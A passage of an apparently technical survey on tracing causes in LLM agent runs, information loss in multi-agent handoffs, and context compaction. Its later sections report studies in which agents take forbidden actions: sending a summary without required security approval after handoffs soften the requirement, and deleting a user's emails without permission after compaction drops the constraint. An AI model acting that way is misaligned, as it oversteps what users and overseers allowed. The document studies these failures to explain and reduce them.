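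The test file would still contain 31, so an agent that opened it would discover the conflict. Changing only the message tests the effect of what the agent saw at that moment. To test all the effects of the expected value, the analyst must also change the test file.

Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Bridge Evidence*, reran a Wikipedia-searching agent on 1,000 questions that each need facts from more than one article. They deleted each paragraph the agent had read, one at a time, kept the earlier steps as logged and let the agent continue. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. An early paragraph named the governor, Linda Lingle, but didn't mention her party. The agent used her name in its next search, which found the answer. The paragraph's similarity to the final answer would have been a poor guide to its importance.

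In 35.7% of 23,322 paragraph deletions, the agent did worse even though the deleted paragraph was useless to a model that saw only that paragraph and the question. The agent's score combined the quality of the answer, the quality of the next search and the number of turns. But on average the agent did very slightly better after a deletion, so some of the harmful deletions may have changed what the agent did next just as any other disturbance would. Deleting irrelevant text would show how often that happens.

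Two runs can diverge very quickly after a change. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* reports a test from a 2026 web-agent study in which researchers removed the agent's first chosen action. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in the original and changed runs only 28% of the time, and the word overlap between their pages was down to 0.52, where 1 means identical. By then, a difference between the runs may have little to do with the item under study. The next state after the change gives the clearest comparison.

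Another option is to keep the later actions fixed. *TrajEvolve* (2026) does this for an agent that has to put a clean knife on a side table in a simulated household. It removes one step, replays the rest as recorded and notes which actions no longer work. Without the visit to the countertop, the agent can't pick up the knife, clean it or put it down. Without the visit to the sink, the only action that fails is cleaning the knife. This shows which actions the simulated household still allows after a step is removed, but not what the agent would have chosen to do instead.

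A restored run can also differ from the original even when repeated restorations agree with one another. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes fail at random, and restored each state five times. The five copies always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position of the random-number generator, and the differences disappeared once the researchers restored that too. Comparing the copies only with each other would not have revealed the problem, so an analyst needs at least one unedited rerun to compare with the original.

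### Random variation between reruns

A language model usually picks each token at random from a set of likely ones, so two reruns can differ even when nothing has changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) notes that the outputs of models on shared servers vary even at the setting meant to remove this randomness. Comparing one changed rerun with one original is therefore not enough to show that the change caused a difference.

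Suppose the agent writes the correct `+ 1` in 80% of reruns when the failure message includes the numbers, and in 60% when it doesn't. The numbers really do help. Yet a single pair of reruns will give the same result in both conditions 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4). In another 12% of pairs, the agent will succeed only *without* the numbers. More reruns narrow the uncertainty:

| Reruns in each condition | Observed difference | Approximate 95% interval |
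|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 points | −35 to 75 |
| 20 | 20 points | −8 to 48 |
| 100 | 20 points | 8 to 32 |

Only the last row rules out no effect at all. Fewer reruns are enough when the outcome hardly varies. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use five per condition to test whether replacing one action rescues a failed run, but they keep only failures that almost always recur. Their score is

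(successes with the new action)/5 − (successes with the original action)/5

The second term is called a placebo because it repeats the original action in the same restored run. A small example from Mahale shows a subtler mistake that this control also prevents. An idle step tosses a coin whose result nothing else uses. A retrieval step then returns 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a tool call copies that value 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the tool call's value. In the observed run both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

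If the analyst reruns either the idle step or the retrieval, along with everything after it, the average outcome is 0.5, an apparent drop of 0.5. The idle step looks as important as the retrieval because the later steps also get new random values. To correct for this, the analyst keeps the original step in place and reruns only the steps after it. These reruns average 0.5 for the idle step, so its effect is zero, and 0.95 for the retrieval, so its effect is 0.45.

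Mahale instead repeats the later steps with their original random values. The idle step then has an effect of exactly zero, but so does the retrieval in about one run in ten, so an effect of zero doesn't prove that a step did nothing. In those runs, the tool call reverses its input, so one of the two values is always 1 and the other 0, and the outcome stays at 0.5.

### Common sources, known facts and redundant copies

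Two states can match perfectly because both came from a third. In the hydrogen example, the standard formula gives energy shifts of −1.25*A* and 0.75*A*, so the second is always −0.6 times the first. An analyst who saw only these two numbers, in that order, in many logs might conclude that the agent calculated the second from the first. Rerunning the agent with altered values shows that it didn't. Changing the first shift but not *A* leaves the second shift the same, whereas changing *A* changes both.

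Agents often create this pattern by writing notes. Suppose the invoice agent had written "cut-off: 1 April" in its plan before writing the program. The date in the program might come from the plan, or the model might have derived it again from the user's request. The analyst can change the plan's date to 1 March and leave the request as it was. If the new program contains 1 March, the model used the plan. If it still contains 1 April, the request was enough to produce the date without the plan, though the model may also have detected the conflict and followed the request.

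A fact already stored in the model's weights causes a different problem. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) gives the example of a documentation page that says a command, `df.append()`, works in version 1 of pandas, the Python library used for the invoices. The page supports the answer, but a model with that fact already stored in its weights will answer correctly without the page. Removing the page therefore doesn't change the answer, so the page gets a score near zero, as an irrelevant page would.

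The January repair has this weakness as well, since any model will have learned in training that January has 31 days. The model may ignore a message that gives 32 as the expected value because 32 is impossible, and the rerun would then suggest that the edit never depended on the message. An analyst can avoid this by tracing something the model couldn't have learned in training, such as an invented invoice number. A rerun with no source gives a baseline for how often the model gets the answer anyway.

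Redundant copies hide dependence in a similar way. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) studied questions about long documents in which a fact appears more than once, for example in a chart and again in the text. They took questions that four models had answered correctly and covered up the copy that the benchmark lists as the source. Between 76% and 94% of the answers stayed correct, compared with 20% to 53% when they covered every copy they had found. Each model had only 25 to 32 questions, but the gap is large. An analyst who removed only the listed copy would often have concluded that the answer didn't depend on the fact.

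Yuan and colleagues separate three questions that are easy to confuse. Removing one copy of a fact tests whether that copy was necessary, and removing every copy tests whether the answer depended on the fact. No combination of removals can show which copy the model used. Giving each copy a different value can show which one the model follows when they disagree, but the model may have relied on a different one when they agreed.

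Some researchers instead divide the credit among the agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes three agents that give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the score unchanged, so each appears to have contributed nothing. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, adds the agents one at a time in every possible order and averages what each one adds. The first agent adds 14 points and the others add nothing. Each agent comes first in a third of the orders, so each gets 14/3 points.

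The same method handles causes that work only together. If a run fails only when two steps both go wrong, correcting either one prevents the failure, so each looks fully responsible. On an artificial example with a known answer, Shah found that the method gave the two steps nearly equal shares of responsibility, 0.44 and 0.45. Equal shares are reasonable for assigning responsibility, but they can mislead in a trace. If there were three copies of a state, the trace would show a link of one-third strength from each, when the model may have read only one.

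### Marking the evidence for each link

Because links rest on such different evidence, Wang and colleagues recommend recording how each one entered the graph: whether the scaffold logged it, somebody inferred it or the agent declared it. For a trace, it also helps to note what remains uncertain. Here is how that might look for the January repair, before anybody runs the agent again:

| Link | Evidence in the log | What remains uncertain |
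|---|---|---|
| Test runner's output → failure message in the context | Call identifier | Whether the scaffold shortened it |
| Failure message → "one day short" in the reasoning text | Similar content | Whether the source line prompted it |
| Failure message → `+ 1` in the tool call | Order in time only | Whether the edit depended on the numbers |
| `+ 1` in the tool call → `+ 1` in the file | File path and identical text | Almost nothing |
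| `+ 1` in the file → 31 on the second test run | The test runs the edited function | Almost nothing |

The log already contains a counterfactual for the last link. The first test run used the same test and the same function without the `+ 1`, and the function returned 30. Since this code involves no randomness, that one comparison is enough to establish the link. The log has no such comparison for the link from the failure message to the edit, because the model wrote the edit only once.

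## What survives when one agent re-encodes another's message

A link in a trace can be certain even if most of the content was lost. When one agent writes a message, a second rewrites it, and a third acts on the rewritten version, the log can show that each message arrived, but not how much of the original information reached the third agent. Information theory puts an upper limit on that amount, and several experiments from 2026 measure how much agents keep.

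### The data-processing inequality

Let X be a fact, Y a message about it, and Z a second message that an agent writes using only Y. Then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

I(X; Y), the mutual information between X and Y, is how much knowing Y reduces uncertainty about X on average. It is usually measured in bits, and one bit of information halves a set of equally likely possibilities. The inequality means that Z can't contain more information about X than Y does, however the agent writes it.

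For example, suppose a program has failed in one of four equally likely parts: card payments, refunds, invoices or tax. An agent that reads the error log learns which part failed, so it has 2 bits of information about the fault's location. It reports that the fault is "in the payment code", which covers both card payments and refunds, so the report carries 1 bit. A second agent reads only this report and tells a third that the fault is in refunds. This message sounds more specific, but the second agent was guessing and will be right half the time, so the third agent still has at most 1 bit of information about the location.

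The limit doesn't hold if the receiver has another way to learn the fact. The third agent could open the error log itself. Or the second agent might already know that the card code wasn't running that day, and infer from this and the report that the fault must be in refunds.

A test in a later version of Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026), *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, shows how much access to the source records can help. An agent planned eight service assignments from short reports and got five right. A reviewer that saw the same reports also got five right. A reviewer that could open the full records got all eight right after reading 2.25 more records on average. The researchers calculated that the decisions based only on the reports were already the best possible with that information, so more reasoning about the reports couldn't have helped.

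### One agent or several on the same token budget

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to teams of agents. If A is the correct answer, C the full context, and M the messages the team writes from C, then I(A; M) ≤ I(A; C). They also show that the lowest possible error rate for an agent with the full context can't be higher than the team's, because the agent could always write the team's messages to itself and answer from those.

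That argument assumes a perfect reader, so they also tested real models. They gave one agent or a whole team the same maximum number of tokens for reasoning text. The questions came from two benchmarks, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and each required several facts. These are average percentages of correct answers across both benchmarks and four models:

| Token budget | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
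|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 37.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 38.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 38.8 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 40.3 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 42.0 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 42.0 |

In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps, workers pass their results forward, and a final agent writes the answer. In a debate, two agents answer separately and then criticise each other. A budget of 100 tokens was too small for useful reasoning in either design. At 500 tokens and above, the single agent had the highest average, though debate came close and often did better than the single agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue.

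The other team designs help explain the gap. At 10,000 tokens, the three designs in which several agents each worked on the whole question scored between 42.0 and 42.3, about the same as the single agent. The two designs that divided the question into parts scored 38.7 and 39.9. This fits the inequality if information is lost when a worker receives only part of a question, but the first three designs also benefit from making several attempts.

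Some correct answers appeared during a run but were lost before the final answer. At 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 124 questions right as a single agent but wrong as a sequential team. In 23 of them, the team's reasoning text contained the correct answer but its final answer didn't. The same happened to single agents in 9 of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

Tran and Kiela also expected teams to do better when a single agent can't make good use of its context. To test this, they damaged the context given to a Qwen model. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent was still ahead, but at 70% the sequential team did clearly better. Masking tokens produced a similar reversal, while adding irrelevant sentences did not. The damaged text gave both systems the same information, so the team must have used it better. The inequality allows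 this because it limits the information available to a model, not how well the model uses it.

### Twelve facts over six handoffs

In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) measured what survives when agents only have to pass a message on. Each test began with a short brief containing twelve invented facts. In a brief about a software migration, these included the ticket's owner, the deadline in days, the old and new port numbers, and a rule against rolling back a database change. One agent rewrote the brief, the next rewrote that version, and so on for six handoffs. Each agent saw only the previous message and had instructions to pass on the complete brief in the same format.

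There were five formats:

- free prose
- prose with an instruction to include every fact and keep names, numbers and codes exactly as written
- JSON, a text format made of labelled fields, with six fixed labels such as `people` and `quantities`
- triples, with a subject, a relation and an object on each line
- key-value lines, with a label and a value for each fact

The strong relay was DeepSeek-v4-flash. The weak one was Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from 2024 with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In every condition, the strong model answered twelve questions using only the message, and a program checked its answers against the original facts. Keeping the same grader meant that a poor score for the weak relay couldn't come from a weak reader. This table covers the 50 briefs that both relays handled:

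| Format | Strong relay: facts correct after six handoffs | Weak relay: percentage points lost between the first and sixth messages |
|---|---|---|
| Prose with the exactness instruction | 100.0% | 14.5 |
| Free prose | 99.8% | 21.8 |
| JSON | 99.7% | 4.7 |
| Triples | 98.5% | 20.7 |
| Key-value lines | 97.7% | 14.2 |

The strong relay kept at least 97.3% of the facts in every format over its full set of 100 briefs. Most of the loss occurred when it first converted the brief, and little changed afterwards except in free prose, which continued to lose facts very slowly.

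After six handoffs, the weak relay had kept between 61% and 82% of the facts. Its first JSON message had only 80.0% of them, compared with 96.2% for prose with the exactness instruction. Over the next five handoffs, JSON fell only to about 75% and rose from fourth place to second, while the instructed prose fell to about 82% but stayed ahead. If each continued to lose facts at its own rate, JSON would overtake the instructed prose after nine or ten handoffs, but Zeng didn't test chains that long.

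JSON's fixed labels may explain why it held up. Each fact has a set place, so the next agent can copy the fields without deciding how to organise them. Key-value lines, whose labels weren't fixed in advance, lost a similar amount at the first step but then lost three times as much as JSON. Alternatively, the weak model may have seen more JSON in training. The experiment included only one fixed-label format, so it can't separate these explanations.

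In another test, each strong agent also had to identify the most urgent part of the brief before passing the brief on. This made the agents write 24 to 53% more, but changed the share of facts that survived by less than two percentage points. The scaffold removed this analysis before forwarding the message, so the result shows that a strong model can do other work and still copy accurately. The test doesn't cover cases where the analysis replaces the original message.

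### Why structure preserves mistakes

Zeng then tested whether a structured message helps later agents correct an error. The weak relay handled the first three handoffs as before. A program then replaced the owner's name with another plausible one, such as "Hassan Petrov" for "Felix Okafor". The relay continued twice from that point, once with the correct name and once with the wrong one. The original name had survived long enough for the program to replace it in 164 of 200 chains.

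The relay copied the wrong name about as reliably as the correct one. The wrong name was still there after the last handoff in 83 to 100% of chains, depending on the format, and the correct name survived in 86 to 100% of the unaltered copies. Zeng found no clear damage to the other eleven facts, but could not rule out a loss of up to 13 percentage points in free prose.

A JSON label can help an agent keep a name in the `people` field, but the original name and the wrong one both fit that field. To detect the error, the agent would need other information that conflicts with the wrong name, and the brief contained none. Every later message was derived from the altered one, so by the data-processing inequality no later agent could recover the original name from those messages alone.

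Some messages contain facts that can be checked against each other. If an agent reports 412 overdue invoices, a total of $618,204.50 and an average of $1,500.50, a reader can divide the total by the count. If a relay changes 412 to 421, the result no longer matches the average, so the reader knows that something is wrong, though not which number. This check works in prose as well as in JSON because it depends on how the facts are related. Zeng tested only a name that no other fact could confirm, so the results don't show how well agents would use such checks.

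### Where the steep losses come from

Other experiments have found much larger losses. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) passed texts through chains of translations, and the content became increasingly distorted. Less random output and tighter instructions reduced the distortion.

The steepest fall in accuracy that Zeng cites comes from the March 2026 version of the paper by Ao and colleagues, in which one agent answered 90.7% of questions correctly and a chain of five answered 22.5%. According to Zeng, a collapse like this requires either agents that transform the content or a weak relay. The strong relay kept nearly everything because it only had to reproduce the brief.

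The intermediate results support part of this explanation. Accuracy was already down to 41.2% with two agents and was 43.5% with three. If small mistakes had removed the same share of correct answers at each of the four handoffs, accuracy would have fallen more gradually, to about 64% after the first. The instructions account for much of the early drop, because the first agent had to analyse the question without answering it and the later agents never saw the question.

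But transformation can't be the whole explanation. When Ao and colleagues had agents send a list of probabilities for the possible answers instead of prose, accuracy was far higher, though this transformation is at least as drastic. In their theory, the loss at each handoff is the information about the answer that the old message contained and the new one doesn't, and these losses add up along the chain. A light edit that removes a necessary fact therefore loses more than a complete rewrite that keeps all the information about the answer.

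*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which accurate messages are useless. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived. Both types are equally likely. If each agent reports the probability that the connectors match, both will correctly say 50%, whatever they have seen. Together the agents know enough to settle the question, but their messages contain none of that information.

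A more complicated version of the test used 60 combinations of orders and products. Combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers, while sending the specifications themselves gave 60. In a different task, three agents each had an independent sensor reading, and their probabilities were enough to recover the exact answer. Probabilities can therefore be enough for one decision but not for another. A third task had nine levels of predicted loss, and the measured loss for a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model was within 0.03 bits of the prediction at every level.

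The sender may also not know what the receiver needs. In another of their tests, one agent had an error code and the other had a table with a yes-or-no entry for each code. With only 64 tokens for messages, the agents got 74 of 100 answers right when the agent with the table sent as many entries as would fit. They got all 100 right when the other agent first sent its code. A more compact encoding of the whole table also worked. But when the table grew to 1,024 entries, the Qwen model received all of it and still got 3 of 25 answers wrong because it misread the message. It got all 25 right once it had more room to reason.

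*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) separates the effect of changing agents from the effect of rewriting. Eight agents took turns at a small game with hidden rules, each leaving a 300-character note for the next. They learned less than one agent that played eight times and kept its full history. The difference disappeared when each new agent received the complete record instead of a note, so the loss came from the notes rather than from changing agents. It arose mostly because each agent wrote its note from the previous one. When the writers could consult the full record, notes of the same length recovered 70 to 82% of the loss in the games where it was greatest.

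Zeng is right that a weak relay can lose a great deal even when it only has to copy, but the claim about transformation is too broad. Transforming a message is harmful when the new version omits information that is needed for the next decision and that the receiver can't get elsewhere.

### When a requirement becomes a suggestion

A message can keep a fact but lose the instruction attached to it. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that wants to send a summary to a vendor before a deadline. The security team has to approve the summary first and hasn't. A reviewing agent notices this, but the handoff describes the approval as a formality that shouldn't delay the work. The next agent acknowledges that approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

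The researchers ran 1,296 tests of this kind with six model configurations. In every test, the reviewing agent had correctly identified the requirement. A model then wrote the handoff under one of several conditions, and a separate model call, which saw the handoff and the goal but not the full policy, chose an action. Permissions never changed during a test, so nothing between the review and the action justified weakening the requirement.

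A complete handoff gave the instruction to stop and stated which approval was missing, who could give it, and what to do in the meantime. The researchers counted a requirement as weakened if the handoff no longer made the action depend on it, either because the handoff left something out or because it reworded the requirement as a caution.

| How the handoff treated the requirement | Requirement weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
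|---|---|---|
| Passed it on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Compressed it repeatedly | 97.2% | 31.9% |
| Compressed it but kept the labelled parts | 27.8% | 0% |
| Left the approval for a later agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
| Followed repeated statements that the risk was low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Fitted it into an existing plan | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Cited a similar earlier case | 38.3% | 24.2% |

Each control passed the requirement on explicitly. The control for the plan condition stated it before the plan, and none of those handoffs weakened the requirement.

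Some of the weakened handoffs had lost the facts, especially after repeated compression, but others still contained them. After repeated statements that the risk was low, the instruction to stop was weakened or missing in 63.9% of handoffs, but the mention of the missing approval was weakened or missing in only 37.5%. At least a quarter of the handoffs therefore still mentioned the missing approval clearly but no longer presented it as a reason to stop.

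In one set of tests, the final agent chose a forbidden action 81.2% of the time when the handoffs were not repaired. Adding a clear statement that approval was missing reduced this only to 73.4%, while adding the instruction to stop reduced it to zero. A trace should therefore record "approval is missing" and "don't send until it is granted" as separate representational states. An analyst who checks only whether the handoff mentions approval will record that the requirement survived even if the instruction to stop was lost.

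These rates apply to the test conditions and don't measure how often ordinary agents ignore requirements. The tests were designed to put pressure on the requirement, and the final agent had instructions to treat an explicit block as binding but a caution as optional. The models also differed widely. Across all conditions, including the controls, the requirement weakened in 16.2% of tests with Qwen3.5-397B and 70.4% with DeepSeek V4 Pro when it didn't reason first. GPT-5.4-mini weakened it in 22.7% of tests but never chose a forbidden action.

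The main scoring method relied partly on judgements by the model that wrote the handoff. To check it, Sun and colleagues had five other models assess 240 handoffs without knowing which condition each came from. Their majority verdict matched the original scoring in 93% of cases on whether the requirement still had force, but in only 65% on whether the handoff named who was responsible. The main difference between conditions is therefore more reliable than the figures on naming who was responsible.

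A safe final action doesn't prove that the handoff was sound. The researchers ran the same 64 handoffs, 95.3% of them weakened, through two versions of the final agent. The first version chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The second, which was told to check for authorisation before acting, chose one in 1.6%. Another agent that received one of the weakened handoffs without that instruction would still see the missing approval presented as a formality.

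## What survives when a context window is replaced by a summary

Compaction is a handoff in which one agent is both sender and receiver. Using the same model on both sides doesn't protect information the summary leaves out, because once the summary replaces the old context, the agent has no more access to that context than a different agent would.

### Compaction in a coding agent

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe how this works in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent:

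1. After each of the model's turns, the scaffold compares the number of tokens used with a preset threshold. Most scaffolds set theirs at 90 to 95% of the context window.
2. At the threshold, the scaffold asks the model for a "detailed but concise" summary. The prompt lists what to include: finished work, current work, the files involved, next steps, technical decisions and the reasons for them, and any user requests, constraints or preferences "that should persist".
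3. The scaffold opens a fresh context with its standing instructions, the summary and a request to continue.
4. The model carries on. When the context fills up again, it writes the next summary from the previous one and whatever has happened since.

At step 3, the user's messages, including the one that set the task, all leave the context, as do the tool outputs and the reasoning text. The files the agent has edited stay on disk. The full transcript often stays in storage too, but the model no longer receives it.

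*Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini CLI requests a summary with a fixed structure, while Claude Code first tries measures that need less computation, such as compressing large tool outputs. Codex warns its users that repeated compactions can make the model less accurate.

Tirmazi and colleagues also explain why agents don't write a fresh summary from the stored transcript for every request. With Claude Fable 5, reading 800,000 tokens of history and writing a 100,000-token summary would cost $13 and take about 26 minutes.

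### Two histories, one summary

Suppose a programmer asks for the January repair in two sessions. In the first, she also tells the agent not to edit the tests. In the second, she doesn't mention them. Both sessions reach the threshold, and the model writes the same summary in each: the function returns 30, the test expects 31, fix it and rerun the tests. If the agent then considers changing the test, it has the same information in both sessions, although the programmer prohibited that change in only one.

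Chai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *KVMEM*, put the argument in symbols. If *C*(*H*) is the summary of a history *H*, lossy compaction allows

*C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂) with *H*₁ ≠ *H*₂

A summary of *B* bits can take 2^*B* values, so if there are more possible histories than that, at least two of them share a summary. From that summary alone, the model can't reliably answer a question that depends on the difference between the two histories. The data-processing inequality expresses the same limit in terms of information. Many shared summaries are harmless because nothing later depends on the difference, but the model has to decide what to leave out before it knows what the rest of the task will require.

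Tirmazi and colleagues work out how long a summary has to be for a given set of questions. They compare compaction to one-way communication, a standard problem in computer science in which Alice sends Bob a single message about her data and Bob uses it to answer a question Alice hasn't seen. Their first theorem states that the shortest summary from which a set of questions can be answered within a given error rate is exactly as long as the shortest message that would let Bob do the same. The proof is short because both problems consist of turning data into a message, then turning the message and a question into an answer. Results about one-way communication therefore apply to compaction.

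Suppose an agent scans a project and records the outside packages it uses. Later, the user supplies a list of packages with known security flaws and asks whether the project uses any of them. Since the list could name any package, the summary has to identify the project's packages exactly. For *N* packages with *m*-bit names, that takes on the order of *N* × *m* bits, about as much as storing the names.

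Another theorem compares writing a summary with keeping selected pieces of the original. Suppose there are 1,024 possible packages, each with a 10-bit name, and the only question is which ones the project uses. A generated summary can record this with one yes-or-no bit per package, or 1,024 bits. A method that can only keep or drop names needs room for 10,240 bits, because the project might use all of them.

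These are limits on information, so a model may still fail to write or read the ideal summary. They cover a single compaction and apply only when the answer has to come from the summary, while a real agent could often open the project's package file again.

Tirmazi and colleagues then tested how close a commercial system comes to the limit. They put 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens, into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and had Anthropic's compaction service summarise them. They stated in the prompt that the summary would be used only to answer whether a given address had been on the list. Over three runs of 200 questions, the model was wrong 50.5, 53.5 and 55.5% of the time, no better than guessing. With the whole list in its context, it was wrong 2% of the time.

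The summaries were about 1,800 characters long and described the list in general terms, mentioning fake PayPal pages and Canadian hockey. At that size, a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits used to check whether an item is in a list, would be wrong about a third of the time, and even a perfect method would be wrong about 26% of the time. Much of the damage therefore came from how little the model wrote. The test covers one service and one unusual task, but short summaries are common.

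### How summaries lose facts and instructions

In *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026) asked four models with 8 to 120 billion parameters to summarise histories of different lengths. As the input grew 48-fold, from about 2,000 to 98,000 tokens, the average summary only tripled, from 981 to 3,015 tokens, so it fell from 48% of the history's length to 3%. Asking for a very detailed summary instead of a concise one made little difference.

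The models also summarized the same history differently from one attempt to the next. Across ten attempts on the longest histories, summary length typically varied by 43 to 172% of the average, depending on the model, and the summaries were less alike in meaning than those of short histories. A fact missing from one summary might therefore have survived in another, so an analyst has to repeat the compaction to learn how reliably a scaffold preserves something.

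Zahn and Chana (2026) measured the loss of facts directly in *Facts as First-Class Objects*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 invented facts about drugs, each with a number to recall. With all the facts in its context, the model answered 99 to 100% of questions correctly at every size up to 7,000 facts, which filled 97.5% of the window. They then had the model compress 2,000 facts from 111,000 characters to about 3,000. Using the summary, it answered 40% of questions correctly and replied to the other 60% that it didn't have the information, never giving a wrong number.

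The 40% figure is a poor guide to how many of the 2,000 facts survived. It is based on 20 questions, so the uncertainty range is roughly 19 to 64%. It also seems too high for a 3,000-character summary. The original facts averaged 55 characters, so the summary could hold fewer than 3% of them in full. Abbreviation could raise that share, but probably not to 40%.

In a second test, Zahn and Chana scattered 20 project decisions, such as a limit of seven retries instead of the usual three, through an 88-turn conversation. They compacted the conversation three times, with more work in between. The model recalled 91% of the decisions correctly after the first compaction, 62% after the second and 46% after the third. Total compression meanwhile rose from 9-fold to 31-fold, so the test can't separate the effect of repeated compaction from that of tighter summaries. The model had reported gaps in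 the drug facts, but here it kept working confidently and broke the rules it had lost, presumably because nobody had asked a question that would expose the gaps.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) studies side constraints, its term for instructions about how to do a task that stay in force as the work continues. In the opening experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but told it not to act until instructed. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction and a scripted message such as "continue", it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the constraint in 28 of those 30. Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions to 13, so the constraint's absence caused much of the problem but not all of it.

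For the main test, they placed one of 15 constraints in the first user message of a long history and checked whether it was still in the summary. The histories came from agents using tools, agents doing research, and ordinary chats. They used two prompts: a general one from Anthropic, and one from an agent framework called Pi that includes a heading for constraints and preferences. The table gives the percentage of constraints that survived:

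| Summariser | Prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | Anthropic | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Anthropic | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Anthropic | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Pi | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Anthropic | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Pi | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

Wang and colleagues report that compaction kept 17% of constraints on average. This is the unweighted average of these 18 results and six more from two methods that shorten a history without summarising it with a language model. Those two methods kept almost nothing. The summaries alone kept 23% on average. Neither average is very informative because the results range from 0 to 98%.

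The chat results probably overstate the losses. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations, so a summariser could reasonably assume that a rule from the first had expired, though it was worded to cover the rest of the session. But losses were also heavy in the research histories for the smaller models, which were single, unbroken runs. And no method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written in real software issues.

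Constraints stated later in the history were more likely to survive. On the tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt kept 36% of constraints from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last. Instructions about how to work, such as which steps to take before answering, survived least often.

Even without compaction, a model follows a constraint less reliably when the constraint is further back in its context. In a test where a model could write freely and call tools, it followed the constraint 73% of the time with the full history and 32% of the time after compaction. Without any constraint, it happened to behave as required 28% of the time. When the researchers put the constraint after the summary, compliance rose to almost 100%. Their remedy therefore uses a small model to read each user message and add any lasting constraint to a list, which the scaffold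 attaches to every summary. The list retained 90 to 95% of the constraints. On the chat histories, instructing the summariser to preserve every constraint retained 25 to 38%.

### Why long tasks can succeed anyway

Despite these losses, Salle and colleagues found little sign that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 do worse on long tasks when they compact often. They tested both models, which have context windows of about a million tokens, on PaperBench, where the agent has to reproduce a research paper; ProgramBench, where it rebuilds a program without seeing the source code; and PostTrainBench, where it trains a small language model.

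The experiment varied the threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Opus averaged about 5 compactions per run at the lowest setting and 0.7 at the highest, while GPT-5.4 averaged about 15 and 2, but their scores barely changed. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a 400,000-token window, did worse on PaperBench at the lowest threshold, scoring 0.38 compared with about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above. It compacted more often than the others at the lowest setting, but GPT-5.4 held up even in runs with 16 or more compactions, so frequency alone doesn't explain the difference.

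No alternative consistently beat an ordinary summary written by the model doing the work. Deleting old tool outputs in addition to summarizing made little difference on PaperBench. Removing earlier reasoning text before the summary lowered GPT-5.4's PaperBench score from 0.59 to 0.43, but didn't lower Opus's. Having the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries lowered GPT-5.4's score by the same amount and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18, but again didn't clearly lower Opus's.

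These comparisons could easily miss a small effect. Each task had two runs per setting, PaperBench was reduced to three papers and ProgramBench to two programs, and the PostTrainBench scores varied too much to support a conclusion. The scores also leave out runs that produced no valid submission. Still, a loss as large as the one Zahn and Chana measured should have shown up if the tasks had depended on the lost information.

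In all three benchmarks that Salle and colleagues discuss, the goal stays fixed and the agent's progress is on disk. After a summary replaces its context, an agent rebuilding a program can read its own source code, run it and see what is missing. But it can't recover an instruction this way if the instruction existed only in the discarded messages.

ProgramBench has three such instructions: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary was already missing 0.92 of the three. The tenth was missing 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Once a summary omits a rule, the next one has no source for it. The models differed widely across all their summaries:

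| Model | Summaries missing all three rules | Summaries missing at least one | Average number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 43% | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4 | 25% | 90% | 1.76 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 80% | 99% | 2.73 |

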